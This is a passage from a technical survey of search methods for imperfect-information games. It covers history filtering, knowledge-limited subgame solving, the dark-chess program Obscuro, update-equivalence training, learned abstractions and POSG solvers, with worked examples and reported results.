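Poker was an unusually favourable game for developing these methods. Šustr and colleagues observe that both players see every action and every chance event after the initial deal. Betting can change the probabilities in a range but cannot add hands to it. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands at the start. After the first three shared cards are dealt, 1,176 hands remain possible, then 1,128 after the fourth card and 1,081 after the fifth. The public state therefore gets slightly smaller as play continues, and less of the game remains to be searched.

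Other games reveal information in less convenient ways. Šustr and colleagues mention blind chess, where a player may learn that a piece is gone without learning which piece took it. In some pursuit games, a pursuer learns that the target is still hidden but not which way it moved.

In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the only public information is the number of moves made, so the *public tree*, which has one node for each public state, never branches. Each public state contains every history of its length. If no player tries a square they already know is taken, there are 9 histories when the first mark lands, 144 after the second, 2,016 after the third and 42,336 after the fourth.

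Re-solving is meant to shrink the problem by discarding whatever play so far has ruled out. In poker, each bet or shared card rules out all the other branches of the public tree. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe has no other branches to rule out, so the new subgame includes all the remaining levels of the original game in full and omits only the early levels, which contain few histories. In a ten-round version of the ring game, re-solving after four rounds omits 4,369 of about 1.2 trillion histories.

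Šustr and colleagues say this is why Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe was the only game in which Monte Carlo Continual Resolving did no better than sampling from the beginning. Monte Carlo CFR without re-solving won 28% of the maximum payoff against a random opponent, slightly more than either version that re-solved.

Many games lie between these two. In the version of Goofspiel that researchers usually test, the players bid with secret cards and learn only who won each bid. The public tree branches on the winner, but the cards each player has used remain hidden. With five cards per player, the largest public state has 30 information states per player. Kubíček and Lisý tested large versions with 10 to 15 cards per player, where the public information at some decisions was consistent with more than 10^18 world states.

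### What a solver still has to visit

Each iteration of ordinary CFR passes through the whole search tree. A search with $10^9$ histories at its depth limit that runs for 1,000 iterations would have to make a trillion history visits for a single move.

Sampling makes each iteration much faster, but it doesn't reduce the number of information states that need accurate regrets. The error bound for Monte Carlo Continual Resolving contains the factor 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability of sampling any ending. Suppose the ring game lasts seven rounds and the program re-solves after four. If it samples uniformly, each ending has a probability of $16^{-7}$, so 1/δ is about 270 million. Sampling can do much better than its bound, especially if most of the tree is irrelevant to good play, but its performance then depends on a property of the game that the theorem does not assume.

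A value function removes the part of the tree below the depth limit but doesn't narrow the part above it. With a depth limit seven rounds into the ring game, the two players' ranges would have about 4.2 million entries, compared with 2,000 for DeepStack's buckets of poker hands. With a limit after ten rounds, they would have 2.1 billion.

Kubíček and Lisý give a formula that shows how width and depth compete. If each player has at most $L$ information states in the current public state and at most $A$ actions per round, a search $D$ rounds deep contains at most

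$$\sum_{d=0}^{D}L^2A^{2d}$$

histories. In poker, $L^2$ is close to the real number of histories at the root: 1,326 × 1,326 is about 1.76 million, and 1.62 million of these pairs don't use the same card twice. In the ring game after four rounds, $L$ is 4,096 and $L^2$ is about 17 million, although only 65,536 pairs are possible. The others contradict each other, as when player 1 has heard "same square" and player 2 remembers picking a different one. A program can save a great deal by leaving out such pairs, but it first has to find the ones that fit.

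### Recovering the possible histories

Poker programs can list the possible histories with very little computation, by going through all pairs of hands and removing those that use a visible card. In *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games*, Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues (2023) study how hard this task is in general. In *history filtering*, a program has to find histories that could have produced a given sequence of public observations, given the players' strategies.

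*Construction*, the easiest useful version, means finding any one such history. *Generation* means drawing one with the correct probability, as Monte Carlo searches do. *Enumeration* means listing all of them, as DeepStack does. Solinas and colleagues call an algorithm efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the length of the observation sequence.

Checking a proposed history is easy, because the program can replay it and compare the observations. Finding one can be much harder, which Solinas and colleagues prove with a game built around logical formulas:

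1. Player 1 secretly sets each of $m$ variables to true or false.
2. In every later step, the game publicly announces a random clause that these settings satisfy. A clause names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a given setting, for example "$y_1$ is true, or $y_4$ is false, or $y_7$ is true".

After $k$ steps, the public state is a list of $k$ clauses. A history fits this public state exactly when player 1's settings satisfy every clause. Constructing such a history therefore means solving *3-SAT*, the problem of finding settings that satisfy a list of three-part clauses. Any list that has a solution can occur in the game.

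This makes construction *FNP-complete*. FNP is the class of search problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a complete problem is one to which every other problem in the class reduces. An efficient algorithm for constructing histories in this game would therefore give an efficient algorithm for every problem in FNP.

The difficulty also affects a program that saves memory by carrying only some of the histories forward. Suppose it starts with 1,000 random settings of 100 variables. Each new clause rules out about an eighth of those that remain, so after 50 clauses the program has about one left on average. Once the last one is ruled out, the program has to construct a new history from the public record.

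The theorem describes what happens as the number of variables, $m$, grows. For a fixed $m$, a program can try all $2^m$ settings, and this number doesn't increase with the length of the game. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that no efficient method can work for every game unless P = NP, but it doesn't establish how hard the task is in any game that people actually play.

### P versus NP after the results of 2026

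P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. If they were equal, constructing a history would be tractable.

A stronger assumption about 3-SAT fell in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c>0$. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

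$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

This grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for any fixed $c$, but faster than any polynomial. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for NP problems in general, such as the travelling salesman problem. The FNP-completeness theorem still holds because it never relied on the hypothesis.

The new algorithm also gives no practical help with constructing histories. According to Szeider's calculation in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

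In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. P versus NP itself remains open. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that it is still unknown whether a computer can *count* the solutions of NP problems in polynomial time. A proof that P ≠ NP would have shown that it can't, since counting solutions is at least as hard as determining whether any exist.

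### Sparse and dense public trees

Solinas and colleagues call a public tree *sparse* if some polynomial $p$ limits the number of histories in every public state, so that $|H_S|\le p(t)$ after $t$ observations, and *dense* otherwise. They found that if a game has finitely many world states and actions, a program can enumerate its histories in polynomial time if and only if the public tree is sparse.

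To enumerate the histories in a sparse tree, the program starts at the beginning of the game and extends every history by one step in all possible ways. It keeps the histories that match the next public observation, and repeats this until it has used all the observations. The list never exceeds the polynomial limit, so no step takes too long. In a dense tree, the number of histories exceeds every polynomial, so writing them down takes too long.

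Poker can be sparse or dense. If each player gets two cards from a deck of $n$, the tree is sparse because the number of deals grows only polynomially with $n$. If each player gets $k$ cards, the tree is dense because the number of deals grows exponentially with $k$. The ring game is dense if it can go on indefinitely, since it has $16^t$ histories.

These labels describe growth, so they are not very informative about a single game of fixed size. Any game with a maximum length is sparse, because a large enough constant bounds the size of every public state. The logic game with a fixed $m$ is sparse too, even though $2^m$ settings may be too many to list. Solinas and colleagues give skat and hearts as practical examples. In both games, the number of possible deals doesn't grow with the length of play, but there are too many to enumerate on current hardware.

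### Sampling deals in Oh Hell

The structure of card games like these makes construction easy, even where enumeration is infeasible. In a trick-taking game, the public record limits the possible deals in two ways. Players must have been dealt every card they played, and anyone who failed to follow suit has no cards left in that suit.

Solinas and colleagues turn the second constraint into a *maximum flow* problem, which involves finding how much can pass through a network of pipes with limited capacities. Cards flow from suits to players. The number of unseen cards in a suit limits the flow out of it, the number of unknown cards in a player's hand limits the flow into it, and no pipe connects a player to a suit they have run out of. If the maximum flow places every unseen card, it gives a valid number of cards per suit for each player. Standard algorithms find the maximum flow in polynomial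 time.

In their example, two players have three unknown cards each, and the three suits have 3, 1 and 2 unseen cards. Player 1 has run out of the third suit and player 2 of the second, so player 2 must hold both cards of the third suit and player 1 the one card of the second. That leaves two cards of the first suit for player 1 and one for player 2. Player 2's card could be any of the three in that suit, so three deals fit the record.

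One valid deal is not enough for a search, which needs deals in proportion to their probability. Solinas and colleagues generate these with a *Markov chain*, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state:

1. Start from the deal that the flow calculation found.
2. List its neighbours, which are the valid deals that a short cycle of card swaps between players can reach, and pick one at random.
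3. Compare how likely the players' strategies make the observed play under the old deal and under the new one. Move to the new deal with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(h')\,|\Omega|}{P(h)\,|\Omega'|}\right\}.$$

Here $P(h)$ and $P(h')$ are the probabilities of the old and new histories, and $|\Omega|$ and $|\Omega'|$ are the numbers of neighbours of the two deals. The formula uses only the ratio of the probabilities, so the program never has to sum probabilities over all deals. Solinas and colleagues prove that the chain eventually visits each history with the correct frequency if the strategies give every action a nonzero probability, but they do not prove how quickly this happens.

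They tested the method on Oh Hell, a trick-taking game with variable deck and hand sizes. They estimated the expected value of a public state when the players followed fixed strategies learned through reinforcement learning. In the largest test, the public state contained 544,320 histories, and 400 samples gave a good estimate. The program kept one sample every 20 steps, so this took 8,000 steps, about 1.5% of the number of histories that a full enumeration would have to construct and weigh. The method also gave more accurate estimates than drawing deals uniformly and correcting their weights afterwards.

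The sampler suits searches that draw one history at a time, such as Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search. It is less useful for re-solving with a value function that needs complete ranges, because a sample of histories does not supply a probability for every information state. Solinas and colleagues also caution that a good value estimate does not necessarily mean better play. Their tests used fixed strategies, but CFR changes the strategies in every iteration, so the program would have to keep adjusting its samples. Enumerating the histories instead is infeasible in the full game of Oh Hell, where a public state can contain more than 10^61 histories with a 52-card deck.

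## Searching without every possible history

Sound re-solving starts from every history in the public state because the best play in one history can depend on what happens in another. But two histories may be connected only by a long chain of "the opponent might think that I might think", and distant histories may have little effect on the current decision. In *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021), Zhang and Sandholm propose a search that follows such chains for only a few steps.

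### Orders of knowledge

The *order-1 set* of an information state $I$ consists of the histories in $I$. The order-2 set adds every history that the opponent cannot tell apart from one of these. The order-3 set adds every history that the program cannot tell apart from one in the order-2 set, and so on. The order-$k$ set, written $I^k$, contains the histories at most $k-1$ links away from $I$, and $I^\infty$ is the smallest possible public state.

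In the Kuhn poker example where player 1 has the queen, the order-1 set contains QJ and QK. KJ and JK join at order 2, and KQ and JQ join at order 3, which completes the public state.

The sets can also stay small while the public state is huge. Suppose chance picks a number $n$ from 1 to $N$, tells player 1 $n/2$ rounded down, and tells player 2 $(n+1)/2$ rounded down. Player 1 can't tell 4 from 5, player 2 can't tell 5 from 6, player 1 can't tell 6 from 7, and so on, so all $N$ numbers are in one public state. But if player 1 knows that the number is 4 or 5, the order-2 set contains only the numbers 3 to 6. The order-$k$ set never has more than $2k$ numbers, however large $N$ is.

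Zhang and Sandholm mainly study order-1 *knowledge-limited subgame solving*, which changes the program's strategy only at the current information state and in the play that follows from it:

1. The program commits to its blueprint everywhere else.
2. It discards every history beyond the order-2 set. The program's strategy there is fixed, so the opponent's best reply is fixed too.
3. In the histories that are in the order-2 set but not the order-1 set, only the opponent's strategy can still change. The program calculates what each opponent choice would earn there, adds these amounts to the gadget game as bonuses, and discards the histories.
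4. It solves the gadget game for the histories that are left.

Because of the bonuses, the simulated opponent still has to account for hands the program doesn't hold, unlike in Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search.

In the ring game, where the public state has $16^t$ histories after $t$ rounds, the saving is large. A player who hears the less informative answer in a round can narrow the other player's square down to three, so an information state has at most $3^t$ histories. Adding the histories that the other player might consider possible raises this to at most $7^t$. With the same budget of $10^9$ histories at the depth limit, a search can look this far ahead in the worst case:

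| Rounds already played | From the whole public state | From the order-2 set | From the order-1 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 rounds | 7 rounds | 7 rounds |
| 4 | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
| 8 | None | 1 round | 4 rounds |
| 12 | None | None | 2 rounds |

The lookahead still shrinks as the match goes on, but more slowly. In dark chess, a single information state can contain $10^7$ histories, and its order-2 set can contain $10^{14}$ or more.

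Zhang and Sandholm also merge histories that reach the same position, which the order-1 search makes possible with some error. Merging can make a program too optimistic in games like poker, but they expect it to do little harm in dark chess, where a position's value depends more on the pieces than on what the players know.

### When separate improvements add up to a mistake

Fixing the rest of the strategy makes the search unsafe. In Zhang and Sandholm's counterexample, chance picks a number from 1 to $N$ and tells only player 1. The players then play Matching Pennies, and player 2 wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ. The number has no effect on the payoffs, so player 1 is unexploitable whenever she plays heads and tails with equal probability, averaged over all the numbers.

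Suppose $N=100$ and the blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time, whatever the number is. Player 2 can win 0.04 points per game by always choosing heads. Player 1 sees the number 17 and re-solves. The search treats the strategy for the other 99 numbers as fixed, so the best correction is to always choose tails when the number is 17. This lowers the average rate of heads to 51.48% and player 2's possible winnings to about 0.03 points per game.

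The search makes the same choice at every other number, so player 1 ends up always choosing tails. Player 2 can then win a full point per game, 25 times as much as against the blueprint. In general, the increase is proportional to $N$. Each choice is an improvement on its own, but together they make player 1 easier to exploit, as in Coordinated Matching Pennies.

### Three ways to restore safety

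One remedy is to write each solution into the blueprint permanently. In the example, the first three updates switch three numbers to tails. The fourth search sets the probability of heads at its number to 8%, which brings the overall average to exactly 50%, so later searches have nothing to correct. Zhang and Sandholm prove that exploitability never rises over a sequence of such updates, for any order of knowledge.

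But the program must play the current match from the old blueprint and use each new solution only in later matches. Otherwise the opponent's play and chance would determine which information state gets the correction, and the counterexample would apply again. The program must also store every solution, and the stored solutions help only if later matches return to the same situations.

The program can instead limit where it searches. Two of its information states conflict if the opponent might be unable to tell a history in one from a history in the other. If the program searches only at a set of information states with no conflicts, and at every one of its own earlier information states leading to them, an ε-equilibrium blueprint remains an ε-equilibrium. The program can choose such a set at random before each match. In the example with 100 numbers, all the information states conflict with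 one another, so it could search at any given number only 1% of the time. A game with perfect information has no conflicts, so the program can search everywhere.

The last result allows a search at every information state but gives a weaker guarantee. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, the order-1 search produces an *affine equilibrium*, a weighted combination of equilibrium strategies whose weights sum to one but may be negative. Suppose a player can choose heads with any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 in equilibrium. Giving the 0.6 strategy a weight of 3 and the 0.4 strategy a weight of −2 yields 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1, so always choosing heads is an affine equilibrium.

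An opponent can exploit such a strategy only by leaving equilibrium, which makes them exploitable too. The theorem doesn't extend well to approximate equilibria, because the blueprint in the counterexample was already close to an equilibrium. The proofs for searching at a restricted set and for affine equilibria also fail for order 3 and above, except in the case of the whole public state.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games*, prove that a modified order-1 search called Safe-1-KLSS is safe. It requires the new solution to do at least as well as the blueprint against every opponent strategy, whereas the ordinary gadget only limits the opponent's best-response value at each information state. Because no single change makes any opponent strategy more profitable, separate changes can't add up to a loss.

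The condition can leave little room for improvement. In the example with 100 numbers, choosing tails more often does worse against an opponent who always chooses tails, so the program has to keep choosing heads 52% of the time.

To reach larger games, Liu and colleagues also limit how the opponent can enter the subgame and what they can do there. This *opponent-limited subgame solving* preserves only "some safety in the limit". In medium-sized poker games, both of Liu and colleagues' methods were orders of magnitude faster than solving the whole public state. The opponent-limited version also improved play in a two-player form of Mahjong that was too large for the older methods.

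The unmodified order-1 search did well in small games. Zhang and Sandholm built deliberately weak blueprints by forcing the program to spread at least a quarter of its probability evenly over its actions at every decision. A consistent error like this should invite overcorrection. These are the exploitabilities before and after searching at every information state, with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

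| Game | Blueprint | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 4 cards, random prize order | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Liar's Dice, 5-sided die | 0.181 | 0.125 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.0124 | 0.0015 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.0207 | 0.0191 |
| Matching Pennies with overlapping hints, $N=100$ | 0.0013 | 0.0098 |

Results got worse only in the last game, which combines the hints about $n$ with a version of Matching Pennies. When the blueprint was an exact equilibrium, the search left it unexploitable in every game tested.

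### Obscuro and Fog of War chess

Chess.com offers dark chess under the name Fog of War chess. Players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. After two moves by each side, a chain of nine links can connect two quite different positions in the same public state. Public states can contain more than $10^{18}$ positions.

Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program for this game used a depth-limited order-1 search. It lost 9–1 to the top-rated player on the site's blitz list, often after gaining an advantage in the opening. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2026), they report that their later program, Obscuro, was the first to reach superhuman level.

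Obscuro uses *knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving*, which keeps the order-2 set in the search tree and lets both players' strategies change throughout it. In effect, it treats the order-2 set as the whole public state. In the example with 100 numbers, the order-2 set contains all 100 histories, so the search would balance them together instead of correcting each one as if it were alone. But searches that start from different numbers could produce different balanced strategies, and the combination might be exploitable.

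At each move, Obscuro does the following:

1. It updates a complete list of the positions that fit its observations. This list has about 17,000 positions on average, and usually no more than a million.
2. It takes over the relevant part of its previous search tree. If fewer than 256 of the possible positions are in the tree, it adds others at random from the list.
3. It builds the gadget game, using its previous search as the blueprint. For newly added positions, it assumes that the opponent knows exactly where every piece is.
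4. It runs a fast variant of CFR on the tree while other processes keep expanding the tree.
5. When time runs out, it chooses among at most three moves. If it can't match the value it expected before the turn, it simply plays the most likely one.

The expansion rule is a variant of growing-tree CFR. To choose where to expand, one player explores while the other follows their current strategy, and the two swap roles each time. The tree can therefore omit positions that arise only if *both* players depart from their strategies. These positions don't affect whether the strategies form an equilibrium, which requires only that neither player can gain by deviating alone.

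Zhang and Sandholm prove that with unlimited time this rule leads to an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game. The theorem applies to the game the search is given, but a knowledge-limited subgame may leave out histories that matter in the full game. Obscuro also plays the final CFR strategy, whereas the theorem covers the average strategy. In Obscuro's search trees, the two players could typically gain a combined total of about half a pawn by deviating from the final strategy.

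The values at the depth limit have no guarantee either. Obscuro takes them from the chess engine Stockfish 14, which assumes that both players can see the whole board. Each history therefore gets one fixed value, as in the one-move search of rock-paper-scissors, where this approach failed. Zhang and Sandholm argued in 2021 that a deeper search reduces this problem, because the opponent can respond in more ways before the values apply. Obscuro's search was 10.7 single moves deep on average, with about a million histories in the tree.

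It ran on an ordinary six-core desktop computer for its matches against people. It won 97 of 100 completed games against players rated 1450 to 2006. It then won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked player, who could study the first ten games overnight before playing the rest. Against the 2021 program, it scored 85.1% over 1,000 games.

Zhang and Sandholm also played the full program against versions with one feature removed:

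| Change to the other version | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|
| Replaces Stockfish with a simple count of pieces and visible squares | 81.9% |
| Allows more random mixing of moves | 70.2% |
| Freezes its strategy outside the current information state | 58.0% |
| Lets both players explore when expanding the tree | 53.3% |

Much of the strength therefore comes from a good evaluation function, which was already available from ordinary chess. But even the version with the simple count scored 55% against the 2021 program, which used Stockfish.

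Nobody has proved that Obscuro is safe or measured its exploitability. Safety is hard even to define for Obscuro because it has no full-game blueprint whose exploitability could serve as the standard. Zhang and Sandholm chose not to use Safe-1-KLSS because it would keep the strategy close to the result of the previous search, which is often poor deep in the tree. Safe-1-KLSS also discards everything outside the order-1 set, so the program would miss bluffs that take many moves to work.

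### One more training step at the table

Obscuro still needs to list every position that fits its observations. Programs for Stratego avoid this by sampling positions from a trained *belief model* and relying on a policy network to play them. Such networks usually learn by *policy gradient*, in which they play many games against themselves and training makes actions with better results more likely.

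The *update-equivalence framework* applies one more training step during the match. The program samples continuations from its current information state, estimates the value of each action, and changes its action probabilities as a single policy-gradient step would. In the form that Kubicek and colleagues use, the new strategy at an information state is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)-\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi^M).$$

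Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and $\pi^M$ is a reference strategy called the *magnet*, such as the network's strategy before the step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new strategy is from the magnet, and $\eta$ sets the penalty for moving away. The solution multiplies each of the magnet's probabilities by $e^{q(a)/\eta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

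In the double-tails game, both players choose heads two thirds of the time in equilibrium. Suppose player 1's network plays this strategy, but its belief model puts player 2's probability of heads at 0.7 instead of 2/3. Heads then seems to be worth 0.7 to player 1 and tails 0.6. An ordinary solver would always choose heads, and player 2 could then lose nothing by choosing tails. With $\eta=0.2$, the step multiplies the odds of heads by $e^{0.1/0.2}\approx1.65$, which raises the probability of heads only from 67% to 77%.

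Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego at a superhuman level, uses this framework. A single small step limits both how much the search can improve the strategy and how much it can harm it, though exploitability may still rise. Extra search time only makes the action-value estimates more accurate.

### Training for longer during the match

Kubicek and colleagues continue the training for many steps, with either of two protections. The first is a version of the resolving gadget that the program never builds as a tree. Before the match, they train a belief model to generate the sequence of actions that led to a possible history. The model corrects for the opponent's earlier play, which the gadget's starting probabilities leave out. During the match, the program repeats these steps:

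1. Draw a starting history from the belief model.
2. Play the game to the end with the current policy network, and use the result to estimate the value of continuing to the opponent.
3. Take the value of stopping from a critic network, assuming that both players follow the blueprint.
4. Train a small temporary network to choose between stopping and continuing.
5. Train the policy network on the sampled game, with a weight equal to the probability of continuing.

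The program needs neither a list of histories nor a table of regrets, so the public state can be any size. If training reached an exact equilibrium of the gadget game with correct stopping values, the usual safety theorem would apply, but in practice the belief model, the critic and the sampled games all introduce errors. The program discards its changes to the network weights after each match, because training on one subgame also affects play everywhere else.

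The other protection is to keep the magnet fixed. In the double-tails example, the probability of heads stays at 77% however long the training lasts. If the program made each new strategy the next magnet, the odds of heads would grow by the same factor with each step, and after ten steps it would choose heads more than 99% of the time.

Kubicek and colleagues prove two bounds for a fixed magnet. Let ε be the exploitability of the pair of magnet strategies, adding both players' figures, and let $\pi^\eta$ be the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. The total change in strategy is at most

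$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1^\eta,\pi_1^M)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2^\eta,\pi_2^M)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta},$$

and the exploitability of the result is at most

$$\mathcal E(\pi^\eta)\le\varepsilon+\lVert R\rVert_\infty\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_\infty$ is the largest payoff in absolute value.

The first bound holds because the players leave the magnet only if the gain covers the penalty. They can gain at most ε in total, so the penalty, which is $\eta$ times the divergence, can't exceed ε. The second holds because a small divergence means the players have moved little probability between actions, and each unit moved can change a payoff by at most $\lVert R\rVert_\infty$.

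The second bound is loose unless the blueprint is nearly perfect. With payoffs between −1 and 1, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.2, it allows exploitability to rise from 0.01 to 0.46. Also, the bounds apply to strategies written as probabilities over complete plans or sequences of actions, whereas a network gives separate probabilities at each decision.

More importantly, a bound for a subgame doesn't carry over to the full game. In the double-tails example, player 1's blueprint is an equilibrium strategy, so its exploitability in the full game is 0. In the subgame, which assumes that player 2 chose heads with probability 0.7, player 1 could gain 0.033 by always choosing heads. The penalized solution reduces this possible gain to 0.023 but raises exploitability in the full game to 0.20. The subgame's bound doesn't cover this increase because it treats player 2's earlier choice as fixed, while in the full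 game player 2 can switch to tails.

The bound on strategy change holds for a knowledge-limited subgame as well as for a whole public state. A gadget's guarantee covers the smaller subgame only under extra conditions, like those of Safe-1-KLSS. If the blueprint is close to optimal in the subgame, the penalty keeps the search from moving far from it.

In small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Battleship, every method, including update equivalence, made weak blueprints less exploitable, and the implicit gadget did best. With the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, the implicit gadget made the strategy slightly more exploitable, probably because training was too short and too noisy.

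For larger games, Kubicek and colleagues played their searching programs against networks from separate training runs. Both sides had 10 or 30 seconds per decision, and the opponent used that time to train further from the start of the game. In Battleship, searching won more than 80% of games, but update equivalence gained only a little. It also gained less than the other methods in every large game they tested. They tested the framework but not Ataraxos itself.

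The methods without a gadget often had higher win rates than the gadget method. Kubicek and colleagues suggest that weighting the training by the probability of continuing may slow learning. Searches over the whole public state improved with more time, while knowledge-limited searches seemed to get worse. The win rates don't show which method is least exploitable.

### Learning a smaller game

A program can also re-solve in the usual way if it first replaces the public state with a smaller one. Kubíček and Lisý do this with LAMIR (Learned Abstract Model for Imperfect-information Reasoning). Older abstractions relied on expert knowledge or on analysing every information state in advance. LAMIR learns its abstraction from complete records of self-play games and doesn't need the rules or a simulator during a match.

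One network produces up to $L$ representative information states per player for each public state, and another assigns every real information state to one of them. Training groups information states by a chosen property, such as the legal actions or the strategy that a policy network has learned for them. Other networks predict each player's legal actions, the next pair of representatives after a pair of actions, the players' rewards, and whether the game is over.

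With these networks, the program can build a search tree in the abstract game. It solves this tree with CFR+, using multi-valued states at the depth limit, and plays the strategy it finds for its own representative. It carries its range and the opponent's values into the next gadget game, as in ordinary continual re-solving. Each player has at most $L$ representatives, even late in a match.

In five-card Goofspiel, with $L=30$ and the player's past actions as the grouping property, LAMIR learned a separate representative for every information state. Its strategy was still slightly exploitable, mainly because of errors in the predicted payoffs. For every grouping property used, LAMIR with a large enough $L$ was less exploitable than a policy network trained alongside it with Regularized Nash Dynamics.

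In larger versions, where ordinary continual re-solving was infeasible, LAMIR won more than half its games against separately trained policy networks:

| Property used for grouping | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal actions | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
| Learned strategy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The better property depends on the game, and LAMIR cannot choose it automatically. For comparison, SePoT won 52% of its games with 13 cards.

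LAMIR learns a nearly exact model if $L$ is at least the size of the largest public state, the chosen property distinguishes all information states, the networks have enough capacity, and the game has no chance events. In that case, the abstraction doesn't make the search any smaller. LAMIR is poorly suited to games like poker because its dynamics network doesn't model chance. Large action sets also remain a problem because the abstraction merges information states but not actions.

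With a smaller $L$, the abstract player forgets parts of its history. In Goofspiel, the legal actions are the cards a player still has, so a player who bid the 9 and then the 3 may share a representative with one who bid the 3 and then the 9. The order matters because a player who wins the first round with a 3 learns more about the opponent's card than one who wins it with a 9. CFR's general convergence proof no longer applies, because it requires perfect recall.

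Convergence results do exist for *A-loss recall* games, in which players lose information only by forgetting their own actions. Kubíček and Lisý say that LAMIR's abstractions have this property if each public observation depends only on earlier public information and the actions in the current round. Goofspiel meets this condition because the winner of a round depends only on the cards players bid in that round. Battleship, Stratego and dark chess do not meet it. In Battleship, for example, a hit depends on where a player placed a ship at the start. Even where CFR converges, it finds an equilibrium of the abstract game, which may be exploitable in the real one.

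## Strategies that use less than the full history

The argument that hidden information allows little lookahead is based on the premise that good play may depend on everything a player has seen and done. A program that could act on a shorter summary of the past would need far fewer information states, but whether such a summary exists depends on the game.

### When a belief can replace the history

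*Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Horák and Bošanský, 2016) showed that some pursuit games allow an exact summary of the history. A pursuer hunts an evader on a graph, and both move at the same time. The pursuer cannot see the evader, but the evader always knows where the pursuer is and is uncertain only about the pursuer's next move. The pursuer earns $\gamma^t$ for catching the evader in round $t$, where $\gamma$ is below 1, so earlier captures are worth more.

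With perfect recall, the pursuer has a separate information state for every sequence of its own moves. If it has a choice of three moves each round, there are 59,049 such states after ten rounds. Horák and Bošanský prove that the value of the game depends only on the pursuer's position and its belief, which is the probability that the evader is at each vertex. This works because the evader has seen everything the pursuer has done, so it knows the pursuer's belief and is missing only the pursuer's next move.

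Suppose the pursuer fixes a strategy. The evader knows its own starting vertex $s$ and picks the best reply to the strategy from there, whatever the pursuer believes. If the strategy guarantees the pursuer $\alpha(s)$ against an evader starting at $s$, it guarantees $\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)$ under the belief $b$. The value of the game is the best of these sums,

$$v(b)=\max_{\alpha}\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s),$$

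and for any fixed number of rounds a finite set of strategies is enough. The solver therefore stores one number per vertex for each strategy instead of a tree of moves. It computes these lists for a game of one round, uses them to compute the lists for two rounds, and so on. The values converge to those of the endless game.

For example, suppose there are three vertices and both players can reach any of them in one move. The pursuer does best by choosing a vertex at random, which catches the evader a third of the time in each round. If the players start apart, the value satisfies $v=\gamma(\tfrac13+\tfrac23v)$, so $v=\gamma/(3-2\gamma)$, or 0.75 for $\gamma=0.9$. This one strategy is enough for every belief, however long the game lasts.

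### When both players are uncertain

If the evader also loses sight of the pursuer, it no longer knows what the pursuer believes. Values then depend on beliefs about beliefs as well as on positions, so a probability for each vertex is not enough to determine them.

*ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact replacement for this case. In a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), the players' actions change a hidden state, and each player receives private observations. The paper converts any two-player zero-sum POSG of limited length into a planning problem whose state is an *occupancy state*, the joint probability distribution over the hidden state, the public observations and both players' private histories. In each round, a player chooses a rule that gives action probabilities for every private history they might have. The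 conversion preserves the payoffs, the equilibria and the limits on what each player knows.

Using occupancy states does not shorten the histories, however. In the ring game, where two players secretly pick squares, an occupancy state after $t$ rounds covers up to $16^t$ histories. The linear program that computes a player's next rule also needs variables for every private history and action.

The advantage is that similar occupancy states have similar values, so the solver can work on a sample and apply the results nearby. Its samples are conditional distributions, each giving the probability of the hidden state and the first player's history as seen from one private history of the second. If every such distribution that can arise lies within a distance $\rho$ of a sample, the exploitability is at most

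$$4m\rho\sum_{t=0}^{\ell}(t+1)\gamma^t,$$

where $m$ is the largest payoff per round in absolute value, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\ell+1$ is the number of rounds. With five rounds, payoffs between −1 and 1 and almost no discounting, this is about $60\rho$. To guarantee an exploitability of 0.1, every distribution would have to be within 1/600 of a sample.

The solver did much better than CFR+ on small test games with a two-hour limit. At a horizon of seven, CFR+ ran out of memory in four of the five games, while the best version of the new solver had an exploitability of at most 0.04 in all five. At a horizon of ten, measuring the new solver's exploitability took too much computation. The solver also performed poorly in some pursuit games at a horizon of only four. In one, with an estimated value between −6 and 0, exploitability was 95 for the basic version and 6 for the best version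 that discarded redundant data. Discarding data made longer horizons feasible, but combining the two ways of discarding it can void the guarantee.

### A signal that matters later

A simpler way to shorten the history is to keep only the most recent observations. Suppose a player sees a coin land heads or tails, then waits $k$ steps, seeing a random card suit at each one. At the end, the player has to say how the coin landed and earns 1 for a correct answer.

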